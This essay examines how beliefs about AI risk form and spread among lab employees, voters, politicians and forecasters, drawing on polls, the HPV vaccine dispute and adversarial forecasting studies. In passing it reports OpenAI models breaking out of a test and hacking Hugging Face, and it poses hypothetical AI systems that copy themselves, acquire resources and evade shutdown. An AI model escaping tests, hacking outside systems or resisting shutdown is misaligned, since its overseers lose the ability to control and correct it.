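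A signature reveals less about private belief when signing carries little risk. Suppose half the staff at each of two companies are seriously worried. At the first, signing could end a career, so only 5% of the worried staff and 0.1% of the others sign. A signature there has a likelihood ratio of 50, and a reader can be 98% sure that the signer is worried. At the second, signing is safer because the chief executive has signed, and 15% of the worried staff and 5% of the others sign. The ratio falls to 3 and the reader's confidence to 75%. Staff at the second company are about four times as likely to sign, but each signature is much weaker evidence of worry.

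For some signers, the risk was losing standing outside the company. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy told "my accelerationist followers" that the decision wouldn't sit right with them, but promised to fight against a permanent pause and to stand with them against death and disease. This person evidently expected to lose some standing and tried to limit the loss by restating shared values. Another OpenAI signer, known online as roon, joked that the organizers had listed him under his pseudonym because it was cooler, which suggests he didn't expect signing to ruin him.

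A letter can also make it easier for others to speak later. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge". In Kuran's terms, employees who were waiting for others to go first could now see that more than a thousand had done so.

### Resignations

Resigning costs more than signing. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept some financial interest in the industry. Mills adds that researchers who had earlier left other companies over safety, particularly Google, had worked there for years and had presumably kept their shares.

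His colleagues' reactions are better evidence of what employees risk by speaking out than his departure is. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat quoted by The Irish Times. "It's just public-facing now." Coxon says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private. If so, Anthropic's staff faced little stigma for being worried but were penalized for telling outsiders. The newspaper spoke to a dozen employees at several companies, who were probably more worried than average, since worried people had more reason to talk.

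Other employees then spoke up. A safety researcher at OpenAI said AI companies needed to slow down, and a Google DeepMind employee wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Leahy called it "a bit of a dam break", which fits Kuran's account of people who have long held a view but wait to voice it until others do. But in July OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, and Coxon said incidents like this had increased his concern. Probably some employees had become more worried and others more willing to speak. Separating the two effects would take anonymous estimates of the risk from the same people before and after the summer.

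Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His willingness to write this about his own company's work suggests that Anthropic readily tolerates employees who voice alarm. It is harder to judge how it treats those who become less worried. A safety researcher there who announced that she had cut her estimate to 0.1% would be questioning the purpose of her own team, and no such announcement seems to have made the news. Perhaps nobody there has changed their mind in that direction, or perhaps those who do keep quiet or leave.

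## Is AI risk becoming a political marker for the public and policymakers?

Most people don't work at an AI company or post on LessWrong, so no professional community cares what they think about AI. Their views could still become a sign of which party they support, as views on climate change have for many Americans. Kahan thinks whether this happens depends less on the facts than on how people first hear about them.

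### Two vaccines

Kahan's main example compares the vaccines for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), two viruses that spread through sex and can cause cancer. In the 1990s, the US Centers for Disease Control recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B, and states required the vaccine for school without political controversy. In 2006 the agency recommended the HPV vaccine for girls of 11 and 12. Dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it, and nearly all refused. Kahan (2013) reports in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that hepatitis B coverage stayed at 90% throughout the fight over HPV, while only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series by 2013.

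Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame the political conflict over the HPV vaccine on decisions by Merck, its manufacturer, which wanted to get ahead of a rival. Merck sought fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to girls because only women faced a serious enough risk to qualify. This gave journalists a story about injecting schoolgirls against a sexually transmitted disease. Merck then paid for a campaign to make the vaccine compulsory, led by a women's group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. It also donated to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered vaccination for school enrollment. Reporters discovered the contributions, and the legislature repealed the order before anyone was vaccinated.

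Public health boards, which attract little attention, had added the hepatitis B vaccine to the same lists. Parents mostly heard about it from pediatricians they had chosen, and pediatricians with different politics agreed about it. With HPV, many parents learned which side opposed the vaccine before they learned what it did. Kahan and Landrum think some of these parents then judged their pediatricians by whether the pediatricians agreed with the parents' own group.

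*Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why?*, by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment that supports part of this explanation. People with opposing values disagreed more about the HPV vaccine after reading balanced information about it. But they tended to agree when they formed the same impression of what public health experts thought.

The vaccines also differed in ways Merck didn't control. The HPV vaccine was for girls of 11 and 12, who are close to the age when parents start to worry about sex, and it launched in 2006, when American politics was more bitter than in the early 1990s. We can't know what would have happened if it had been introduced through health boards. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, a 2026 preprint, suggests that party leaders' messages explain more of the partisan gap on vaccines than biased reading of evidence does.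 Corrections reduced people's fear only when the source was someone in their own party. An issue could therefore become partisan mainly because people trust their own side's leaders.

### Do cultural values predict views on AI?

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) applied two of Kahan's value scales, individualism and egalitarianism, to AI. Its spring 2021 survey covered 3,524 US adults and 425 students, most of them technology workers, who were finishing an AI course in an online master's program. The survey also measured general risk aversion and distrust of technology.

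In the public sample, a model with age, income, politics and similar factors explained 8% of the variation in support for government regulation. Adding these four values raised that to 20%. For support for "careful management" of AI, the share rose from 9% to 24%. The values barely helped to predict support for using AI, which depended mostly on whether people expected to benefit.

These increases probably exaggerate the influence of groups. The distrust scale included the item "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and anyone who agrees with that will want AI to be managed, whatever their group thinks.

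In these results, egalitarians and individualists, who usually oppose each other in disputes about technology, both expected to benefit from AI more than other people did, so they hadn't yet taken opposite sides on AI. Conservatives were less keen than liberals on both AI and regulating it. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, likewise found in five survey experiments that conservatives trusted AI less. In 2021, it would have been reasonable to guess that Republicans would become the more worried party.

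### The parties have swapped places

Republicans were the more worried party for a few years, but they no longer are. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party, including independents who lean toward it, who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
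| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 points |

The partisan gap in concern about AI is half as large as it was in 2021 and has reversed. Most of the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. The news about AI was the same for everyone, so people seem to be following their party.

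But people could also have changed their views for good reasons. A Democrat who thinks AI is safe only if the government regulates it should have become more worried when an administration hostile to regulation took office. A Republican who trusts that administration could reasonably have become less worried. Their disagreement would then be more about Donald Trump than about AI. Pew's question also covers far more than catastrophe, so someone who fears for her job or dislikes a nearby data center would count as concerned.

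On other questions, the gap between the parties ranges from almost nothing to about 25 points. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats saw at least some risk to society from AI. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats considered the risks "very serious". The parties seem to agree that there is a risk but disagree about how serious it is.

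The closest question to one about extinction from AI was in another YouGov survey, published in March. In it, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. The gap is only 9 points, but some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

The partisan gap may have grown during 2026. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. By October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Between the two polls, company leaders began calling for a slowdown and Trump opposed one, so Republicans may have followed him. However, the pollsters use different samples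 and methods, so one of them would have to repeat its own question to confirm the change.

Attitudes to AI companies have also split by party. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed these companies about equally in 2024, but that Democrats had almost no favorable view of them by 2026. Republicans have also become more skeptical in one respect, as Gallup (2026) found that the share of them who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year.

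There is less evidence from other countries. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism and limited knowledge, and say AI hasn't yet strongly polarized advanced democracies. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports on a study in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides in North America. Both studies are mainly about the economy, and neither can show whether German or Italian parties have swapped places as the American ones did.

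### What voters hear from politicians

Trump sends the clearest signal to Republicans. He opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. He has also signed an executive order limiting state regulation of AI, according to Built In's *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America’s Next Political Fault Line*.

Many Republicans disagree with him. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That autumn, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that the government test advanced AI systems before companies release them. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, both signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Voters' views also seem to cross party lines. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a socially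 conservative think tank, found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to blocking state AI laws in three polls during 2025. The institute supports AI safeguards, so the wording of its questions may have contributed to this result.

Campaign money also crosses party lines. Leading the Future, a political committee, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It backs candidates in both parties who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a rival group, Public First Action, which backs candidates in both parties who favor safeguards. Voters who see advertisements from both groups may learn that AI is controversial without learning which side their party is on.

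Political strategists could turn AI risk into a partisan issue. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a survey on AI and the cost of living by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm. ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, says the last slide shows that the firm wanted to learn which messages about AI increase support for Democrats. Parties routinely test messages, and this firm's were apparently more about prices and jobs than extinction. But if Democrats campaign on the dangers of AI, Republicans will have a reason unrelated to the evidence to doubt those dangers.

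The insult "doomer" has a similar effect, because it treats a high estimate of the risk as a personality type. It began within the technology world and could apply to someone in either party. But in August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". When an official uses the word, a Republican who is worried about AI may wonder whether saying so sounds disloyal.

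For now, neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that Democrats led 51% to 46% in April on which party would handle AI better, a lead within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in September. About 4 in 10 people in the Associated Press poll trusted neither party.

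### Policy staff answer to different people

A machine learning researcher's reputation depends mostly on other researchers, while a legislative aide's job depends on a politician who has to win elections, often against rivals from the same party. If that politician decides that talk of AI catastrophe helps the other side, the aide may have to write speeches dismissing it.

This affects what the aide says more than what she believes. Everyone understands that she writes for her boss, so she can stay worried without feeling dishonest, whereas a researcher is expected to believe what she publishes. Preference falsification is therefore probably more common among policy staff than among researchers, and easier to reverse, since an aide who moves to a new office can say the opposite the following week.

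Officials may disagree about government more than about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys from 2022 and 2023. Republican and Democratic officials had fairly similar expectations of what AI would do, but Republicans were less willing to regulate it. By 2023, most of the Republicans supported regulation too, and the parties seemed to be getting closer. The surveys ended before Trump returned to office, so they can't show whether this lasted.

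Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how such agreement can break down. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identified four possible triggers: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they prefer, which interest groups take part, and which policy area the issue ends up in.

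The HPV dispute had at least two of these triggers, since Merck brought in a divisive interest group and moved the decision from health boards to legislatures. AI risk could become partisan or stay bipartisan. If an AI system copied itself to avoid shutdown, a national security committee might treat the incident as a threat to the country, which could worry members of both parties. A committee considering new rules for business might divide along party lines over the same facts, because its members already disagree about regulation. Staff who want to keep the issue bipartisan therefore have reason to care which committee handles it.

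### Is AI risk the new climate change?

AI risk isn't yet a political marker, at least in the United States. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country, so the odds of a Democrat saying this were about 12 times the odds for a Republican. For YouGov's question about "very serious" AI risks, which shows one of the largest partisan gaps, the odds ratio is just under 3. Most Republicans and most Democrats also agree that the government should keep AI under human control.

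AI also matters too little to most voters to work well as a political marker, since people are unlikely to lose friends over a subject their friends rarely discuss. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

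AI risk could quickly become a partisan issue. Global warming became one after the late 1990s, when Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell pollsters that it had begun. But some issues, such as genetically modified food, haven't become partisan. Kahan points out that ideology explains almost none of the variation in how risky Americans think such food is. He also warns, in his article on vaccines, that calling an issue partisan can help make it so. Headlines that call AI the next partisan issue may therefore do some harm even if they are premature.

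A large gap between the parties on a plain question of fact, such as whether AI systems have ever escaped their developers' control, would suggest that AI had become like climate change, especially if the gap were widest among people who know a lot about AI. A wider gap in the polls wouldn't be enough, because the parties could disagree about regulation while agreeing about the danger. Researchers could also repeat Kahan's experiment on scientific experts with an invented computer scientist. If Republicans and Democrats disagreed about his expertise as sharply as they do about a climate scientist's, AI risk would have become a marker of party membership.

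The next change of president will provide another test. If a Democrat takes office and supports rapid AI development, and Democrats then stop worrying about AI while Republicans start again, it will be hard to argue that either party was responding mainly to evidence.

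## What happened when concerned and skeptical groups argued for eight weeks?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. The gap was widest on AI, where the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups' forecasts were often closer for the near future. The experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, and AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

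Some readers thought the tournament hadn't given argument a fair chance. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten some smart people thought AI was overhyped, and he wasn't prepared to argue with them.

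In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more support. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the tests or questions that would settle their dispute. The full report is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

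### Who took part and what they did

The 11 members of the skeptic group came from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for explaining their forecasts well and working well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. For the concerned group, the organizers wanted 11 people who would probably put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

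As extra preparation, the skeptics read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays on AI by Open Philanthropy's cofounder Holden Karnofsky, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues don't mention giving the concerned group similar preparation on the skeptics' case.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Each had to summarize the other's view before they looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. The organizers moderated about 35 of these calls. The rest of the discussion took place on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative. The organizers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

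### How far they moved

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, once at the start and again at the end:

| | Concerned group | Skeptic group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Odds at the end ÷ odds at the start (medians) | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Mean at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Mean at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
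| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| People who lowered their estimate | 6 | 4 |
| People who raised their estimate | 0 | 5, plus one correcting a typo |

The concerned median moved 250 times as far as the skeptic median in percentage points, but the two moved by similar proportions in odds. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the skeptics' rose by a fifth, which reduced the ratio between them from 333 to 208. If the ratio kept shrinking at that rate, the two groups would need more than 11 further projects of the same length to meet.

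Even this small convergence is uncertain. The skeptics' mean fell while their median rose, so they moved toward the concerned group only if measured by the median. The median of 11 people is the sixth-highest answer, which a few participants could easily have shifted.

The concerned group clearly became less worried, but mostly for reasons other than the skeptics' arguments. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three cited policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had come out in March, and governments and the public were starting to react. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures had just signed a public statement about the danger. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. The skeptics' arguments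 could therefore have persuaded at most three of the 11.

Like Kokotajlo in 2026, the three who cited policy became less worried because other people had begun to share their concern. A member of a worried community can give that reason without losing standing in it.

### Did they understand each other?

The study is good evidence that avoiding the case for danger doesn't explain the disagreement, at least among these 22 people. If the skeptics had been unworried only because they hadn't read that case, 80 hours of reading and arguing about it should have moved them a lot. They could also explain it. At the end, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments mostly matched the opponents' own. Both groups reported, for example, that skeptics think killing everyone is very hard and that extinction would require many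 things to go wrong.

The match was imperfect. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

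The skeptics were willing to make alarming forecasts about AI. Their median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The skeptics put the chance that AI would cause at least one of them within 1,000 years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

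The two groups disagreed mainly about when these outcomes might happen. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of one of them occurring before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the period. The skeptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Some skeptics expected AI to struggle for a long time with physical work and with a few important tasks that still need people. They also thought society might choose not to deploy a powerful system widely, or find it too expensive to do so.

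The skeptics' 30% estimate would be strange if they were protecting a reputation for never taking AI danger seriously. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another objected to being called a skeptic at all. But people who argue about AI risk mostly compare estimates for this century, so a forecaster can give an alarming estimate for the year 3000 without seeming to have sided with the concerned group.

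### Whose change of mind would matter

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe. The organizers used these two estimates to calculate how likely each person should consider a catastrophe if the answer was no.

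They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. A question scores well if she is unsure of the answer and learning it would change her estimate a lot. Even a question about a terrifying event scores badly if she is nearly certain the event won't happen, because she expects to learn little from the answer.

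The calculation uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when someone is certain and highest when p is 50%. If c is the chance of a yes, then

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p if yes) + (1 − c) × H(p if no)]

Dividing the result by H(p) gives the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. That share is about 2% for Alice's question, compared with 100% for being told for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

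For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, would say they had halved their estimates. The five were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. The skeptics' was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. These are the medians for each group, calculated separately for each column:

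| Question | Group | Chance of yes | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Skeptic | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% | 0.43% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Skeptic | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |

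The median skeptic wouldn't change their view at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds. The concerned group would give some weight to the superforecasters' opinions, but much less than to the alignment researchers'. The skeptics' second-ranked question was whether a panel of superforecasters would be more than 90% sure that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100.

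Many popular topics did much worse. For example, both groups saw a 20% chance that AI would become a partisan issue in the United States by 2030, but the median participant in each group would not change their estimate of AI risk if it did.

The question about alignment researchers was also the one that Rosenberg and colleagues expected to push the two sides furthest apart. They illustrate this with two participants they call Riley and Claire. Riley, from the concerned group, starts at 30% and would go to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, or to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Halved estimates would therefore bring the two closer together, but Riley thinks this is only 20% likely and Claire thinks it is 1% likely. Under their combined forecast, the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and the expected gap between Riley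 and Claire grows from 30 points to about 33.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The skeptics gave this a 1% chance, and their median risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance and would become slightly less worried if it didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to remove about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair from the two groups.

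### Evidence or acceptance?

Rosenberg and colleagues think both groups are more likely to follow their friends because of informational influence than normative influence, which would mean following them to stay in good standing. They base this on the content of the questions.

Participants had to imagine a world in 2030 in which people they respect had changed their minds. Those people would presumably have a reason, such as surprising new evidence, that would probably convince the participants too. Participants' comments on other questions suggest that they usually answered this way, by considering what else would be true in a world where the event had happened.

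The numbers give this reading some support, since neither group's median response looks like plain conformity. If the median concerned participant simply copied the alignment researchers, she would halve her estimate from 25% to about 12%. She would instead lower it to 6%, perhaps because she imagines that a research breakthrough changed their minds. The median skeptic would go only to 1%, well below the 5% that the median superforecaster would have reached.

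However, these were ten-minute answers, which can be unreliable. The organizers asked twice whether AIs would kill people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% when participants spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said particular new policies would barely change their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates that spring because of policy news.

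A bigger problem is that the question could hardly have detected normative influence. It asked how likely a catastrophe would be if certain people changed their minds, which is a question about evidence. Someone who would give in to pressure from her friends would still treat it as one, and she might not know that she would give in.

Informational influence also doesn't explain why each group trusts its own people so much more. A skeptic whom the report calls Gus wrote that alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me". They hadn't convinced Gus so far, so Gus saw no reason to follow them automatically if they changed their minds, and said it would depend on their reasons. This is a sensible answer, but someone who chose which experts to trust by whether they agreed with the group could give the same one.

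The comparison is also a little unfair to the skeptics, because the question about alignment researchers covered only good news. A person who already thinks these researchers exaggerate doesn't learn much when they stop. Still, a researcher who gives up a belief that her career depends on is unusually credible, so we might expect the skeptics to become slightly less worried, and two of the nine who answered said they would.

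### What the study can't separate

The groups' failure to converge fits several explanations equally well. Both groups may have already taken the arguments into account, since most of the concerned participants had known them for years and the skeptics had spent four months on them in the tournament. People protecting an identity would also keep their views, and so would people who trust different forecasting methods. Rosenberg and colleagues think differences over method were an important part of the disagreement.

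The choice of participants made large changes less likely. The organizers wanted people who held opposing views and could defend them well, which probably excluded most waverers. They also had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without arguing, so nobody can say how much of the drop from 25% to 20% would have happened anyway.

The organizers also didn't vary the social consequences of changing one's mind. The report uses aliases, so participants' friends couldn't learn from it who had changed their minds. But participants met their opponents on video and discussed their reasoning on a shared forum, so they weren't making up their minds in private. Dividing participants into two groups may even have created some loyalty to those groups. Participants wrote about the "risk-concerned team" and the "skeptic camp", and one skeptic complained that the other team spent too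 much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity".

Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the concerned group had more to lose. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster gives up very little by deciding that the risk is 2% rather than 0.1%. If so, the concerned group should move less. Measured in odds, it moved slightly more, but mainly because of the news, so the result is little evidence for or against the theory. The commenter may also underestimate what superforecasters have to lose, since forecasters value a reputation for sober judgment.

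Small changes in belief are common when scholars work with their rivals on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars typically had new data to discuss, whereas the AI groups had mostly arguments and forecasts about events up to 77 years away.

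### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers seem to change their minds more easily. In March 2026, Nate Soares, one of the five alignment researchers in the 2023 question, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions afterward.

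*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at an event that lasted a little over an hour. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed anonymous surveys both before and after. The main question asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In odds, that is an increase by a factor of about 1.3, which is about the same size as the decrease in the concerned group's median over eight weeks.

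The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard or read about the subject:

| Prior exposure | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The speaker co-wrote the paper and has an interest in showing that his talks persuade people. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate was already 50%, compared with the 5% that machine learning researchers gave in 2023. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped for. Field's short readings, which had a comparison text, produced no significant change among AI experts.

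The difference between newcomers and experts is harder to dismiss because it doesn't help Soares's case. Self-described experts may have moved less because they felt committed to estimates they had probably defended in front of colleagues. Newcomers may also have moved more because they had read less, so more of the talk's arguments were new to them. The groups began with similar estimates, so the experts weren't already too worried to move higher.

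Prior knowledge is the better explanation for most of the pattern. Almost two-thirds of the 89 had retired or worked outside academia. Kestin and Soares didn't ask who worked on AI, but many of the 32 people who had read a great deal probably had no job or reputation that depended on their answer. As a group, the 32 were still only about a third as likely to move up as people who had read a little. However, people reported their prior exposure only after the event. Those surprised by the talk might have decided they hadn't known much beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

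The ten experts may not need a separate explanation. None of them moved up, but there would have been about an 8% chance of that even if each had been as likely to move up as someone who had read a great deal. Only two moved down, which could easily be luck. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. If so, an argument changed these two experts' minds in the opposite direction from the one the speaker was urging.

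## Is trusting base rates or trusting expertise itself a group identity?

The two groups in the 2023 study disagreed about AI and also about how to forecast. The skeptics relied mostly on how similar things had turned out before, while the concerned group gave more weight to arguments about how advanced AI would behave. If members of a community respect each other partly for the method they use, they may have more reason to defend that method than to defend any single estimate.

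### The inside and outside views

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) distinguishes two ways of forecasting. People who take the inside view forecast from the details of the case at hand, while those who take the outside view set most of those details aside and look at how similar cases turned out. People naturally treat their own problem as unique and neglect statistics on past cases, which tends to make them too optimistic.

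The LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints an example from 1976, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman belonged to a team writing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the members wrote down how much longer they would need, and their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team about similar projects. The expert said that about 40% of those teams had given up and the rest had needed another 7 to 10 years. He thought their own team was slightly below average. The members didn't dispute this, but they didn't want to draw the embarrassing conclusion, so they carried on and finished about eight years later.

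Philip Tetlock found a related difference among nearly 300 political experts, from whom he collected almost 30,000 predictions starting in the 1980s. He called some "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and others "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the foxes predicted more accurately, while neither years of experience nor working in the relevant field separated accurate experts from inaccurate ones.

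Foxes don't always take the outside view. A fox forecasting an election might average a base rate, a poll and a friend's detailed theory. Their open-mindedness can also hurt them, an exception to Tetlock's main finding (Econlib, 2006). Tetlock had experts imagine detailed stories about how different futures could come about, an exercise that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. The foxes found so many of the stories plausible that their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Someone who reads a lot of vivid scenarios about AI catastrophe, or a lot of reassuring ones, could make the same mistake.

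### Two numbers for the same risk

Suppose a forecaster lists 1,000 major technologies, from fire to the smartphone, and notes that none has caused human extinction. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened:

chance next time = (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (cases so far + 2)

This gives 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%, which was the median skeptic's starting estimate. But the forecaster could count only technologies that serious scientists have feared might end humanity. If she lists four, including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, the same rule gives 1 in 6, or about 17%. The rule doesn't determine which list she should use. The absence of past extinctions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to count a technology that had killed everyone.

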